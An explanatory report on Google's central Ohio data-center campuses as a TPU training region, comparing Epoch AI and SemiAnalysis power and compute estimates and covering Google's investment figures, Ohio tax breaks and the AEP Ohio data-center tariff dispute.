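# Google's central Ohio data centers as a second TPU training region

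## What has Google built and announced in central Ohio?

Google runs three data-center campuses in central Ohio (New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster) and has filled them largely with TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips it designs for training and running AI models. In September 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis described the three campuses as one of Google's two main multi-campus training regions; the other is in Iowa and Nebraska. It forecast that the Ohio region would reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025.

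A training region is a set of campuses close enough together, and linked by enough optical fiber, to work on one training run. Each campus is one site with several data-center buildings. Google wires the TPUs in these buildings into pods, groups of up to several thousand chips that share a dedicated high-speed network. The relevant TPU generations are v5e, v5p, v6e and v7, and how useful a building is for AI depends heavily on which generation it holds.

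The sizes given below are estimates by Epoch AI, not figures from Google. Epoch AI is a research organization that identifies cooling equipment in satellite images and uses it to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. This is called IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that Google's facility power is about 1.2 times IT power at peak, so a site with 333 megawatts of IT power would need roughly 400 megawatts in total. The average overhead over a year is lower. Deloitte reported 10 percent for the Ohio sites in 2023, in an impact study prepared for Google (2024).

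Epoch AI also converts the chips into H100-equivalents, which express the computing capacity of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. One H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory or the network between chips.

### The campuses

New Albany is the oldest of the three. Google's subsidiary Montauk Innovations LLC bought 447 acres there, in Franklin and Licking counties, for $54.5 million, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *New Albany will be site of $600M Google data center*. The site is at 1101 Beech Road SW, across from a Meta campus. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* lists four working AI buildings and a fifth close to completion. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the industry newsletter measuredai, counts seven, six of them working. The original data center probably explains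 part of the gap. Google had finished it by May 2023, according to Construction Dive, almost a year before the first building on Epoch AI's list opened.

The Columbus campus covers 480 acres at 5076 South High Street, on the far south side of the city, and belongs to Magellan Enterprises LLC. The measuredai newsletter and Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* both list four working buildings and one under construction. The Lancaster campus, in Fairfield County, is much smaller, with 121.5 acres at 105 Whiley Road under the name Table Mountain Industries LLC. The newsletter lists its second building as still under construction. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* lists both buildings as working and has better evidence, since it cites steam visible over both by March 2026.

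| Building | Working from (inferred) | IT power added | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany 1 | April 2024 | 67 MW | 34,000 |
| New Albany 2 | September 2024 | 77 MW | 39,000 |
| New Albany 3 | June 2025 | 78 MW | 95,000 |
| New Albany 4 | October 2025 | 111 MW | 156,000 |
| New Albany 5 | nearly complete in May 2026 | not yet counted | not yet counted |
| Columbus 1 | April 2024 | 65 MW | 33,000 |
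| Columbus 2 | March 2025 | 65 MW | 57,000 |
| Columbus 3 | October 2025 | 86 MW | 121,000 |
| Columbus 4 | May 2026 | 87 MW | 121,000 |
| Columbus 5 | July 2027 (projected) | 83 MW | 244,000 |
| Lancaster 1 | January 2024 | 68 MW | 35,000 |
| Lancaster 2 | October 2025 | 69 MW | 95,000 |

The last two columns diverge because the chips improve. Epoch AI expects the fifth Columbus building to deliver nearly six times as much computing per megawatt as the first.

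The dates in the table are less certain than they look. Epoch AI works from a few high-resolution images per campus and generally treats a building as operational once the cooling units are in place and the construction mess is cleared. The May 2026 date for the fourth Columbus building falls between a February image that shows fans missing from three cooling towers and an August image that shows the building finished. For the first Lancaster building, Epoch AI relied partly on a Google spokesperson's remark in 2023 that the site would open later that year. The July 2027 date for Columbus comes from a notice for a transmission line that will bring the site another 100 megawatts. However, water vapor over the cooling towers in early 2026 confirms that nine of the twelve buildings in the table were running by then. The exceptions were the fourth building at Columbus and the unfinished fifth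 buildings at Columbus and New Albany.

In July 2025, Google switched on 28 cooling-tower fans at Beech Road in New Albany that were audible 0.46 miles away, measuredai reports. This also fits the timeline, since it was weeks after Epoch AI's date for the third building. After complaints to the city council, Google committed to dismantling and rebuilding the towers between June and August 2026.

The newsletter also describes a fourth site, 84.7 acres at 2565 Harrison Road NW in New Albany, again under Montauk Innovations. It lists one 275,000-square-foot building with an expected cost of $500 million and construction from December 2025 to the end of June 2027. This site needs more caution than the other three because, without a city or state record for the parcel, the details come only from the newsletter. Google's own pages name only New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster as its central Ohio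 locations, and the New Albany council resolution on Montauk dates from 2018, years before the Harrison Road project.

All of these sites do other work besides AI. ABC News' *Google to invest another $2.3 billion into Ohio data centers*, which covered Google's June 2024 announcement of more spending, lists Search, Gmail, Maps, Cloud and YouTube among the services they support. Google also sells computing to other organizations from a Columbus cloud region, which it calls us-east5. Ferenchik's *Google to invest another $2.3 billion in central Ohio data centers* reports that the region opened in 2022 and that its customers include the state of Ohio, Nationwide, Wendy's and Huntington National Bank. Every building in the table opened in 2024 or later, so the cloud region must have started somewhere else, perhaps in the original New Albany data center or in rented space. It is unclear how much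 of the newer buildings' capacity goes to such work. Epoch AI counts all of it as AI computing, but marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user of New Albany and Columbus.

### The announcements

In 2018, Google negotiated tax breaks for a possible $600 million data center under the name Montauk Innovations. The trade publication DCD identified the project as Google's while the company was still saying it had no confirmed timeline. Google broke ground in November 2019.

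Google's next expansion was under way well before the company publicized it. Satellite images indicate that land clearing for the newer New Albany buildings began in March 2021. Around that time, Columbus was considering a tax abatement for a "speculative" $300 million data center on farmland on the Far South Side, according to Bricker Graydon's *Columbus City Council considers incentives for $300M data center on south side*. By October 2021, crews were clearing land in Columbus and Lancaster. Google announced those two campuses only in May 2023, with construction under way, and put its total investment in Ohio at more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *Google to build new data centers in Central Ohio*.

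Google then announced two larger investments. Kasler's *Google announces $1.7 billion investment in 3 Central Ohio data centers* reported that in August 2023 Google promised another $1.7 billion across the three campuses, on top of $2 billion already spent. In June 2024 Google added $2.3 billion to a stated $4.4 billion, for about $6.7 billion in all. The earlier $2 billion and $1.7 billion total $3.7 billion, so about $700 million of the $4.4 billion was not announced separately. Google did not say how the $1.7 billion or the $2.3 billion would be split among the campuses.

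Google's *Ohio* page puts the company's investment in the state since 2019 at more than $20 billion. An earlier page, *Central Ohio, Ohio*, listed $4.4 billion.

Much of the jump comes from a change in what Google counts. Its older state totals covered mainly the physical construction of data centers. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the totals also include servers and networking equipment starting with the 2025 U.S. Economic Impact Report, and the company has revised past years to match. Google appears to have made the change public in 2026, because the Ohio summary from that edition, *Investing in the Ohio economy, helping create economic growth and jobs*, gives economic results for 2025 and mentions a training certificate launched in 2026. The accounting change can't explain the whole increase, because seven of the ten working buildings in the table opened after the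 June 2024 announcement, and Google had to build and equip them. Google has not published its old total under the new method, so outsiders can't separate the new money from the reclassified money.

Google's project elsewhere in Ohio doesn't explain the increase either. It is a $1 billion data center in Franklin Furnace, in Scioto County in the far south of the state. County commissioners confirmed Google's role in January 2026, according to *Google Confirmed as Company Behind 500,000 Square Feet Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026). Mass excavation began only that summer, and the trade directory entry Baxtel's *Google* lists June 2029 as the completion date for one of the two halls. The $20 billion is formally a statewide figure, but nearly all of it must have gone to central Ohio.

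Epoch AI's estimates of capital cost are higher, at $12.6 billion for New Albany, $11.5 billion for Columbus and $5.2 billion for Lancaster, or $29.3 billion in total. Each works out to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, whatever the mix of chips. The cost estimates are in effect the power estimates multiplied by a nearly constant price, so any error in the megawatts causes a proportional error in the cost. That price must include chips and servers, because the estimate for New Albany alone is almost twice what Google had announced for all three campuses by mid-2024.

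Both figures now cover buildings plus equipment, and they are easier to reconcile than they look. Google's is a minimum ("more than") and probably runs only to around the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's running total was $26 billion. The fourth Columbus building added $3.3 billion to that total in 2026. Google also designs its own chips, and may pay less for them than a general price per megawatt implies. However, Google's total includes the original New Albany data center and other equipment that Epoch AI leaves out, which raises it relative to Epoch AI's.

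### Tax treatment

When Google announced the $1.7 billion expansion in August 2023, Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted said the state had offered no tax credits or other public incentives for it, according to CBS News' *Google to invest another $1.7 billion into Ohio data centers*. This was true only in the narrow sense that the state offered no new incentive. Google didn't need one because it already had an incentive that covered everything it might build in Ohio.

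That incentive is an exemption from sales tax on data-center equipment, under *Section 122.175* of the Ohio Revised Code. The Ohio Tax Credit Authority granted it to Montauk Innovations in 2018, at 100 percent for 15 years, with an option to extend it to October 30, 2058. Google's contract applies to any facility in the state, according to cleveland.com's *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026). To extend the term to 40 years, Google had to invest $8 billion in Ohio, and by its own current figures it has invested far more. The contract also sets a minimum annual payroll of $2.5 million. The Youngstown radio station WYSU (2026), drawing on contract documents that the Statehouse News Bureau obtained, also reports that the exemption runs through at least 2058. Google therefore paid no Ohio sales tax on any server in the 2023 expansion. *Google Gets $43.5 Million Tax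 Break for Ohio Data Center* (Chow, 2019) reported that Husted defended the exemption at the 2019 groundbreaking, arguing that charging the tax would have driven Google out of Ohio.

The value of the exemption has grown with the spending. *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*, from the watchdog group Good Jobs First, records a 2018 estimate of $43.5 million on a $600 million investment. In 2026 Signal Ohio obtained a state spreadsheet that lists $600 million for Google's affiliate, with a warning that the exemption has no cap and the final cost could be "significantly higher". Signal Ohio treats the $600 million as a total over the 40 years, while cleveland.com reported it as a possible yearly value. The total seems more likely, given the tax rates. Ohio's sales tax is 5.75 percent, and the state and local losses for 2024 in CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*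 imply a combined rate of about 7.5 percent. A single exemption at that rate would save $600 million on $8 billion of purchases. It would save $1.5 billion on $20 billion, though the true saving must be lower because land and wages carry no sales tax.

In December 2018 New Albany's council considered *Resolution R-50-2018* (City of New Albany, 2018), which authorizes a Community Reinvestment Area agreement with Montauk and a second agreement on water and sewer service. Ohio uses Community Reinvestment Area agreements to abate property tax on new buildings. The resolution doesn't give the abatement's rate or term. Chow's report gives the term as 15 years, and measuredai, which ties Google's agreement to the Harrison Road parcel, gives the rate as 100 percent. In Columbus the council approved a 15-year abatement worth about $54 million for the South High Street site, and the developer agreed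 to pay the Hamilton school district at least $600,000 a year in place of the district's share of the tax.

A company with a 100 percent abatement may still have to make payments. Many data-center owners in New Albany make yearly payments, with guaranteed minimums, to keep their abatements, according to the City of New Albany's *City Finances*. In the city's example, one large data-center investment brought in as much for 2024 as income tax on a $178 million payroll, or about $3.6 million at the city's 2 percent rate. The city does not name the company.

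The sales-tax exemption cost Ohio about $1.6 billion across all companies in 2025, eleven times the official forecast, and legislators have tried to cut it back. Their bill, which stalled in June 2026, would have applied only to future agreements. "We can't go back, that cake is baked and half eaten," the Republican senator Brian Chavez told reporters (WYSU, *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?*, 2026). *Ohio data center tax break is for next governor to decide on* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that in August Governor Mike DeWine left the decision on the exemption to his successor.

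## Is it really a gigawatt-scale region?

Google's three Ohio campuses may have reached a gigawatt around the end of 2025, but only if the count includes power for uses other than AI. Estimates for AI alone are roughly 500 to 700 megawatts.

### The forecast

SemiAnalysis's *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) forecast that the three Ohio campuses would total "1 Gigawatt by the end of 2025" and said that New Albany already held TPU v4, v5 and v6. It didn't specify whether the gigawatt was IT power or facility power, or whether it covered AI alone. However, the passage is about Google's "massive TPU footprint", so most readers would have taken the figure to mean a gigawatt of AI computing.

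SemiAnalysis gets such numbers from its *Datacenter Industry Model*, a database that it sells to companies and investors. The database tracks more than 6,000 facilities using property records, permits, satellite images and public-records requests. It counts "critical IT power", which suggests that the gigawatt figure for Ohio was IT power too. A newsletter subscription doesn't include the database, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check which buildings SemiAnalysis included or how much power it assigned to each.

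Around January 2026, just after the forecast fell due, SemiAnalysis released a video ranking the ten largest AI data centers. It counted linked campuses as one entry, and Google's Columbus and Omaha clusters took the top two places. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus sites had more than 1 gigawatt of total capacity, enough to meet the forecast, but that only about 500 megawatts of it was for AI.

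Other publications give the same numbers but add little independent confirmation. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* credits SemiAnalysis as a source. It also dates the start of construction to 2007–2008, more than a decade before Google broke ground in New Albany. The measuredai newsletter gives about 1 gigawatt in total and just over 500 megawatts for AI, which match the other figures so closely that they probably have the same origin. The newsletter forecasts that the AI part will reach a gigawatt by the end of 2026.

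### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's figures are public, so anyone can add them up. They rest on the fact that nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the steps. Analysts count the cooling units in a satellite image, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they calculate:

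IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Where possible, the analysts compare the result with permits, utility filings and company statements.

Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. The main difficulty is estimating a cooling unit's capacity, which depends on operating conditions and could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This test was lenient because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data.

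One of Epoch AI's examples is hard to reconcile with its own site estimates. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which closely matches a permit. Epoch AI says cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so this building should have at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Yet *Google Omaha* lists the buildings there at 79 megawatts each. If the Ohio buildings also had more than twice their listed power, the region would easily have passed a gigawatt in 2025.

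Two other pieces of evidence support the smaller figure. Patel and colleagues describe three connected Google buildings that can together shed close to 200 megawatts of heat, or about 67 megawatts each. The planned transmission line at Columbus will bring 100 megawatts of facility power, which Epoch AI assumes is all for the fifth building. That building would then have 83 megawatts of IT power.

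Epoch AI's estimates for the three campuses add up as follows, with facility power taken as 1.2 times IT power:

| Date | New Albany | Columbus | Lancaster | Total IT power | Total facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 144 MW | 65 MW | 68 MW | 277 MW | about 330 MW | 141,000 |
| End of 2025 | 333 MW | 216 MW | 137 MW | 686 MW | about 820 MW | 665,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 333 MW | 303 MW | 137 MW | 773 MW | about 930 MW | 786,000 |
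| July 2027 (projected) | 333 MW | 386 MW | 137 MW | 856 MW | about 1,030 MW | 1,030,000 |

By these estimates, the AI buildings fell short of the forecast on both measures of power. If every estimate for the end of 2025 were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the true IT power would be between 490 and 960 megawatts, still short of a gigawatt. Errors that vary from building to building would partly cancel and narrow this range. But Epoch AI applies one cooling model to similar Google equipment at all three campuses, so its estimates could easily all be wrong in the same direction. One estimate in five is also off by more than a factor of 1.4.

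The later totals are probably too low, because they leave out the fifth building at New Albany. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this building was three months from opening, but it still lists both the current and projected power of the campus as 333 megawatts. An earlier edition of its data included the building, with an opening date of December 2026 and about 120,000 H100-equivalents. If the building is about the size of the other four, it would add 67 to 111 megawatts of IT power, bringing the region to 840 to 884 megawatts of IT power, or 1,010 to 1,060 megawatts of facility power.

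If the building opened on schedule, the region's AI buildings passed a gigawatt of facility power in the second half of 2026. Their IT power will be at most about 970 megawatts even when the fifth Columbus building opens. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists several revisions between October 19 and November 6, 2026, but none for the Ohio campuses.

Estimates of computing capacity are much less stable than estimates of power. Epoch AI has lowered its power estimate for the four working New Albany buildings by 2 percent, from 339 to 333 megawatts, but raised its computing estimate by 57 percent, from 207,000 to 324,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images can't show what is inside a building, as the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI therefore has to infer the chips from what Google was probably acquiring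 about three months before each building opened.

### Why the two sources differ

SemiAnalysis estimates a total of more than 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2025, with about 500 of that for AI. Epoch AI's total is lower, at 686 megawatts, but its AI figure is higher because it counts all 686 as AI.

The other services that Google runs from these campuses could easily explain the gap between the two AI estimates. The estimates agree if ordinary servers take up a little over a quarter of the power in the newer buildings.

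The gap between the totals is harder to explain. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. This probably excludes two buildings at New Albany, which is the difference between Epoch AI's count and measuredai's. The TPU v4 chips that SemiAnalysis reported at New Albany are also evidence of older buildings there. Epoch AI doesn't list TPU v4 chips at New Albany, but its *Google Papillion* lists them at a Nebraska campus where the first tracked building was running by January 2023.

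Two older buildings would not be enough to reach a gigawatt of IT power, however. Google's newer Ohio buildings had 65 to 111 megawatts each at the end of 2025, so two more in that range would raise the total from 686 to between 816 and 908 megawatts. The rest of the gap could come from rented space or an error in either estimate. It would also disappear if SemiAnalysis meant facility power, because the same buildings would then total 980 to 1,090 megawatts of facility power.

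Both sources estimate capacity, and Google's actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For the 820 megawatts of facility power at the end of 2025, the average draw would be about 490 to 660 megawatts.

The average overhead is also lower than the peak factor of 1.2. For 2024, measuredai reports 7 percent at New Albany and 6 percent at Columbus.

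### A check against the utility's load

AEP Ohio's electricity deliveries provide a rough check that doesn't depend on satellite images. The Columbus Dispatch (2024) reported in May that data centers in central Ohio were drawing about 600 megawatts from the utility's transmission system. Industrial News' *AEP files proposal to handle surging data centre development in Ohio* describes this as the actual load in April 2024. The figure covers every company in the area, including Amazon and Meta.

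According to Epoch AI, three Google AI buildings were running in the region in April 2024, with a combined 200 megawatts of IT power, or 240 megawatts of facility power. They could have accounted for at most 40 percent of the 600 megawatts, and probably much less, since two of them had only just opened. Google's older data center and the other companies could account for the rest.

By the end of 2024, Epoch AI's total had risen to 277 megawatts of IT power. At 60 to 80 percent of facility capacity, those buildings would have drawn about 200 to 265 megawatts. According to Data Center Dynamics, AEP added almost 450 megawatts of large data-center load in Ohio in December 2024 alone, so the 600-megawatt figure is too low for the utility's load at year-end.

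Epoch AI's estimates pass this test, but it could expose only a large overestimate, because the utility's total doesn't separate Google's power use from that of other data centers. The forecast was still ambitious. To reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025, Google needed capacity for two-thirds more power than all of central Ohio's data centers had been drawing 20 months earlier.

### Comparison with other sites

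Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which puts that site first.

| Site or group of sites | IT power | H100-equivalents |
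|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Google Iowa/Nebraska (four sites) | 852 MW | 837,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Google central Ohio (three sites) | 773 MW | 786,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, New Albany | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Google New Albany alone | 333 MW | 324,000 |

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart, so it lists Google's Ohio campuses separately. None of them comes close to the top five. New Albany is smaller than a Google campus in Oklahoma, which Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* lists at 368 megawatts. But if the three Ohio campuses were counted as one site, they would rank fourth in both power and computing.

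Counted together, Google's central Ohio data centers would have ranked first in computing capacity for a few weeks in late 2025. The earlier edition of Epoch AI's data gives them a total of about 440,000 H100-equivalents at the end of October, compared with 370,000 for the largest single site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta. New Carlisle passed the Ohio total in late December. SemiAnalysis explicitly excluded Google when it called Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, the largest single cluster in operation.

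Google's Iowa/Nebraska region is now slightly larger than its Ohio region. Epoch AI lists 237 megawatts each for *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha* and *Google Papillion*, and 141 for *Google Lincoln*. Ohio was ahead at the end of 2025, with 686 megawatts to 553, but Iowa and Nebraska overtook it in July 2026, after three buildings opened there in about two months. The fifth New Albany building would make the two regions about equal. However, the Iowa/Nebraska total leaves out the older western part of Council Bluffs, where Patel and colleagues estimated close to 300 megawatts of IT capacity, some of it for TPUs. Epoch AI also projects faster growth in Iowa and Nebraska, with Omaha and Lincoln together adding 300 megawatts by mid-2028.

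Adding up the campuses' capacity assumes that Google can use them as one machine, which depends on the fiber and software that connect them. If each campus runs its own jobs, 773 megawatts only measures Google's AI capacity around Columbus. Single-site figures rely on a weaker version of this assumption, because a company can divide one site among many jobs too. A fair regional ranking would also have to combine other companies' neighboring sites. For example, Meta connects Prometheus to rented data centers nearby, according to measuredai.

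## How does AEP Ohio supply the power?

AEP Ohio delivers electricity to Google's campuses but doesn't generate it. Central Ohio has no large power plants feeding the regional grid, so its electricity arrives over long-distance transmission lines. By 2023 the utility had committed so much of those lines' capacity that it stopped signing contracts with new data centers. Google then disputed the utility's terms for new connections. In November 2026, however, the two companies jointly proposed an upgrade.

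### Who does what

AEP Ohio, which went back to the name Ohio Power Company in autumn 2026, owns the local lines and substations and charges for their use. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market across 13 states and Washington, D.C., and plans large new lines with the utilities.

The energy itself is a separate purchase. Ohio law lets customers choose their own supplier, and large users generally do. Customers who don't choose get AEP Ohio's default service, which the utility buys at wholesale auctions, according to a PUCO announcement in the Athens Independent. Data centers make this riskier because a single one can add a huge load to the default service and later leave. The power company Constellation told PUCO that bidders raise their prices to cover that risk, so every default customer pays more. *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising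 Energy Costs* (Ford, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission ordered new protections meant to keep the cost of serving a data center off other default customers' bills.

All three Google campuses are in AEP Ohio's territory, according to the newsletter measuredai. Google's joint proposal with the utility supports this for Columbus. Lancaster is the least certain because the newsletter cites no contract or line filing for that campus.

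### Why delivery capacity is scarce

According to AEP Ohio's figures in PUCO's July 2025 order on data-center rates (filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case by Walmart, 2025), peak demand in central Ohio was about 4,000 megawatts, including 600 megawatts for data centers. The utility had signed agreements for another 4,400 megawatts by 2030, including 4,000 megawatts for data centers.

Those agreements would bring the data-center load to about 4.6 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* forecasts 5 gigawatts by 2030, so signed agreements support most of that forecast. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for July 2027, Google's three campuses would account for about a fifth of the load.

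About 50 other customers had asked for more than 30,000 megawatts but had not signed anything. Their requests came to more than three times AEP Ohio's 2023 peak load of 9,388 megawatts.

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing service agreements with data centers in central Ohio and put new requests in a queue. The company said a study that summer found that adding more load without reinforcing the grid would risk voltage collapse, and therefore blackouts. Once load reached 10,000 megawatts, planners expected another 1,500 megawatts to overload equipment across the region and possibly require a new extra-high-voltage line. They expected another 4,500 megawatts to require three new lines at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage on the American grid.

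Little public evidence supported the pause. Meta's subsidiary Sidecat complained that AEP Ohio had produced only a one-page summary of its studies. An association of competing electricity suppliers pointed out that the utility's official forecast from March 2023, the month the pause began, showed almost no growth. AEP Ohio replied that it had left out speculative load to avoid overbuilding.

PJM's board approved about 300 miles of new 765-kilovolt lines and a new substation in February 2026, according to the newsletter measuredai. The newsletter gives a cost of roughly $1.2 billion and an in-service date of June 2030. AEP Ohio's parent company is building the project in a joint venture with the utilities FirstEnergy and Evergy. The fifth Columbus building is due three years before the lines, so Google can't count on them for any of the buildings it has under way.

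### The data-center tariff

On July 9, 2025, PUCO approved special terms for data centers with more than 25 megawatts of new load. The vote was 5–0, according to PUCO's minutes (2025). The commission also told AEP Ohio to end its pause on new connections as soon as possible.

A contract under the tariff lasts up to 12 years, with as many as four years for the data center to ramp up and eight more after that. The customer can leave after five of those eight years if it pays a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Customers with weaker credit ratings must also provide a guarantee or collateral.

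The best-known rule sets a minimum for a data center's billing demand, the number of megawatts on which AEP Ohio bases its monthly charges. AEP Ohio describes the rule as requiring a data center to pay for at least 85 percent of the energy it has subscribed to use, but customers don't have to buy energy they never use.

In the simple version of the rule, a data center that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays as if it had used 85. The real minimum is slightly lower because it follows a sliding scale. For contracts above 75 megawatts, the formula is:

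minimum demand = 57.5 MW + (contracted capacity − 75 MW), up to 85 percent of contracted capacity

Under this rule, a customer with a 100-megawatt contract pays for at least 82.5 megawatts. The full 85 percent applies only to contracts above about 117 megawatts. A second rule raises the minimum to 85 percent of the customer's highest billing demand in the previous 11 months, if that is higher. The same customer would then pay for at least 85 megawatts if it had recently used its full 100. The earlier minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys, or 65 megawatts for this customer.

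The scale adds up the new load of affiliated companies, so Google would quickly reach the full 85 percent if it expanded at several Ohio sites under the tariff.

Google's older contracts are almost certainly exempt from the tariff, which doesn't cover agreements signed before it took effect. Customers can expand under those agreements by up to 25 megawatts without losing the exemption. All nine of the Google AI buildings running by the end of 2025 opened after AEP Ohio stopped signing new agreements in March 2023, so Google probably secured their power before then. The measuredai newsletter says Google's data centers are subject to the 85 percent minimum, but this can be true only of newer load.

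Despite the exemption, the tariff applies to any expansion of more than 25 megawatts that Google signs up for. If the utility can't meter the new load separately, the tariff applies to the whole site. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* adds that the terms for exempt data centers are still open to review in AEP Ohio's general rate case.

### The dispute over who pays

Google opposed the tariff. In October 2024 it signed a rival settlement with Amazon, Microsoft, Sidecat, a manufacturers' group and others, according to PUCO (2025). The settlement would have applied to any new load above 50 megawatts at one site, in any industry, but only where AEP Ohio could prove a shortage of transmission capacity. Customers could also have accepted a longer contract in return for a lower minimum payment.

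Google and its allies argued that the data-center tariff was discriminatory. Ohio law bars a utility from charging customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions, and they said AEP Ohio had shown no measurable difference between data centers and other large users. Google also called the utility's pause on data-center connections unlawful, and objected that AEP Ohio had waited more than a year to bring the matter to PUCO and had never paused connections for anyone else.

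Google wanted PUCO to investigate cheaper ways of getting more capacity from existing lines. It argued that utilities have little reason to look for them, because they earn a return on capital spending.

AEP Ohio answered that data centers were different because they accounted for nearly all the growth, and a downturn in one industry could leave the utility with lines that nobody needed. The utility said its duty to serve new customers didn't extend to connections that would endanger supply for existing ones. The Ohio Energy Group, another party to the case, noted that both settlements left the underlying rates unchanged, so a data center that forecast its needs accurately would pay the same as under the ordinary tariff.

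The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state agency that represents residential customers, sided with the utility. It and a group for low-income customers argued that the lower minimums in Google's settlement would encourage inflated forecasts, leaving other customers to pay for capacity that data centers reserved but did not use.

The most concrete evidence on costs came from a witness for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. He calculated that 6,407 megawatts of new data centers, with a minimum payment of 60 percent, would guarantee about $2.1 billion over eight years in present value, while a new line would cost customers about $1.2 billion over 40 years. His conclusion that a 60 percent minimum would be enough depends on his assumption that AEP Ohio would need only one line. Three lines at the same price would cost $3.6 billion, and even an 85 percent minimum on the same load would guarantee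 only about $3 billion.

PUCO chose the settlement backed by AEP Ohio and the Consumers' Counsel. It found that the transmission shortage was real and that the companies causing it should pay an appropriate share of the cost.

The commission upheld its decision in early September 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Energy Group to Appeal Discriminatory PUCO Decision to Ohio Supreme Court* (2025). News 5 Cleveland lists Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the challengers the commission turned down. The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court that November. The Scioto Post reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined the appeal, but The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026) describes it as the manufacturers' case. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

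The manufacturers' main complaint is that AEP Ohio exaggerated demand. *Ohio Data Center Power Dispute Heads To State Supreme Court* (Burke, 2026) reported that projected new demand fell from about 30,000 to 5,700 megawatts once developers had to commit money. AEP Ohio takes the drop as proof that the tariff works, while critics take it as proof that the original forecast was inflated. They can both be right, since the utility conceded during the case that much of the 30,000 megawatts might never appear, and said the tariff was meant to find out how much would. The remaining 5,700 megawatts is still more than half of AEP Ohio's 2023 peak load, so the shortage doesn't depend on the larger number.

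The tariff doesn't fully protect other customers, though. Two wholesale power suppliers, Buckeye and AMP, told PUCO that nothing in either settlement required data centers' minimum payments and exit fees to offset wholesale transmission costs. If a data center left early, the suppliers' customers could have to pay part of those costs. AEP Ohio replied that PUCO had no authority over wholesale rates, and the suppliers acknowledged that they might have to go to federal regulators.

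### Google's own connections

Two line projects for Google's Ohio data centers are public, including the 100-megawatt line that Epoch AI links to the fifth Columbus building. Whether the tariff applies to this power depends on when Google signed for it. Because of the pause, Google probably signed either before March 2023, which would make the power exempt, or after the July 2025 ruling.

The other project is a proposal that Google and the utility filed with PUCO in November 2026. It would replace 50-year-old wires on 15.5 miles of line in Columbus, according to Google Cloud's *Google and Ohio Power Company Announce New Initiative to Unlock New Capacity* (2026). The utility already planned to rebuild these lines with standard steel-core wires. Google would pay an extra $10.8 million for wires with a composite core, which sag less when hot and so can carry more current.

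The project is due in service by late 2028 and would give Google 24 megawatts of already contracted power about two years early. Without it, Google would presumably wait until late 2030, after the 765-kilovolt lines are due. Once the 765-kilovolt lines are running, the project's new wires would make room for more than 700 megawatts of additional demand along the route. The announcement doesn't reserve that capacity for Google.

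The price is small compared with the cost of the buildings and equipment that would use the power. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt of IT power, 24 megawatts of facility power would support about $760 million worth. Google would pay about 1.4 percent of that to use them two years sooner.

Both PUCO and the Ohio Power Siting Board still have to approve the project. Andrew Gula of Conserve Ohio, a group that opposes data centers, called the $10.8 million "a relatively small amount of money" to advance construction "that nobody wants," according to The Times Leader's *Google wants to partner with power company on transmission lines* (2026). The utility replied that the project would improve reliability without adding costs for other customers. Gula is right about the amount, but he mainly objects to data centers themselves. The utility's promise covers only the better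 wires. It doesn't settle who pays for the original rebuild or for the 765-kilovolt lines that the extra 700 megawatts depends on.

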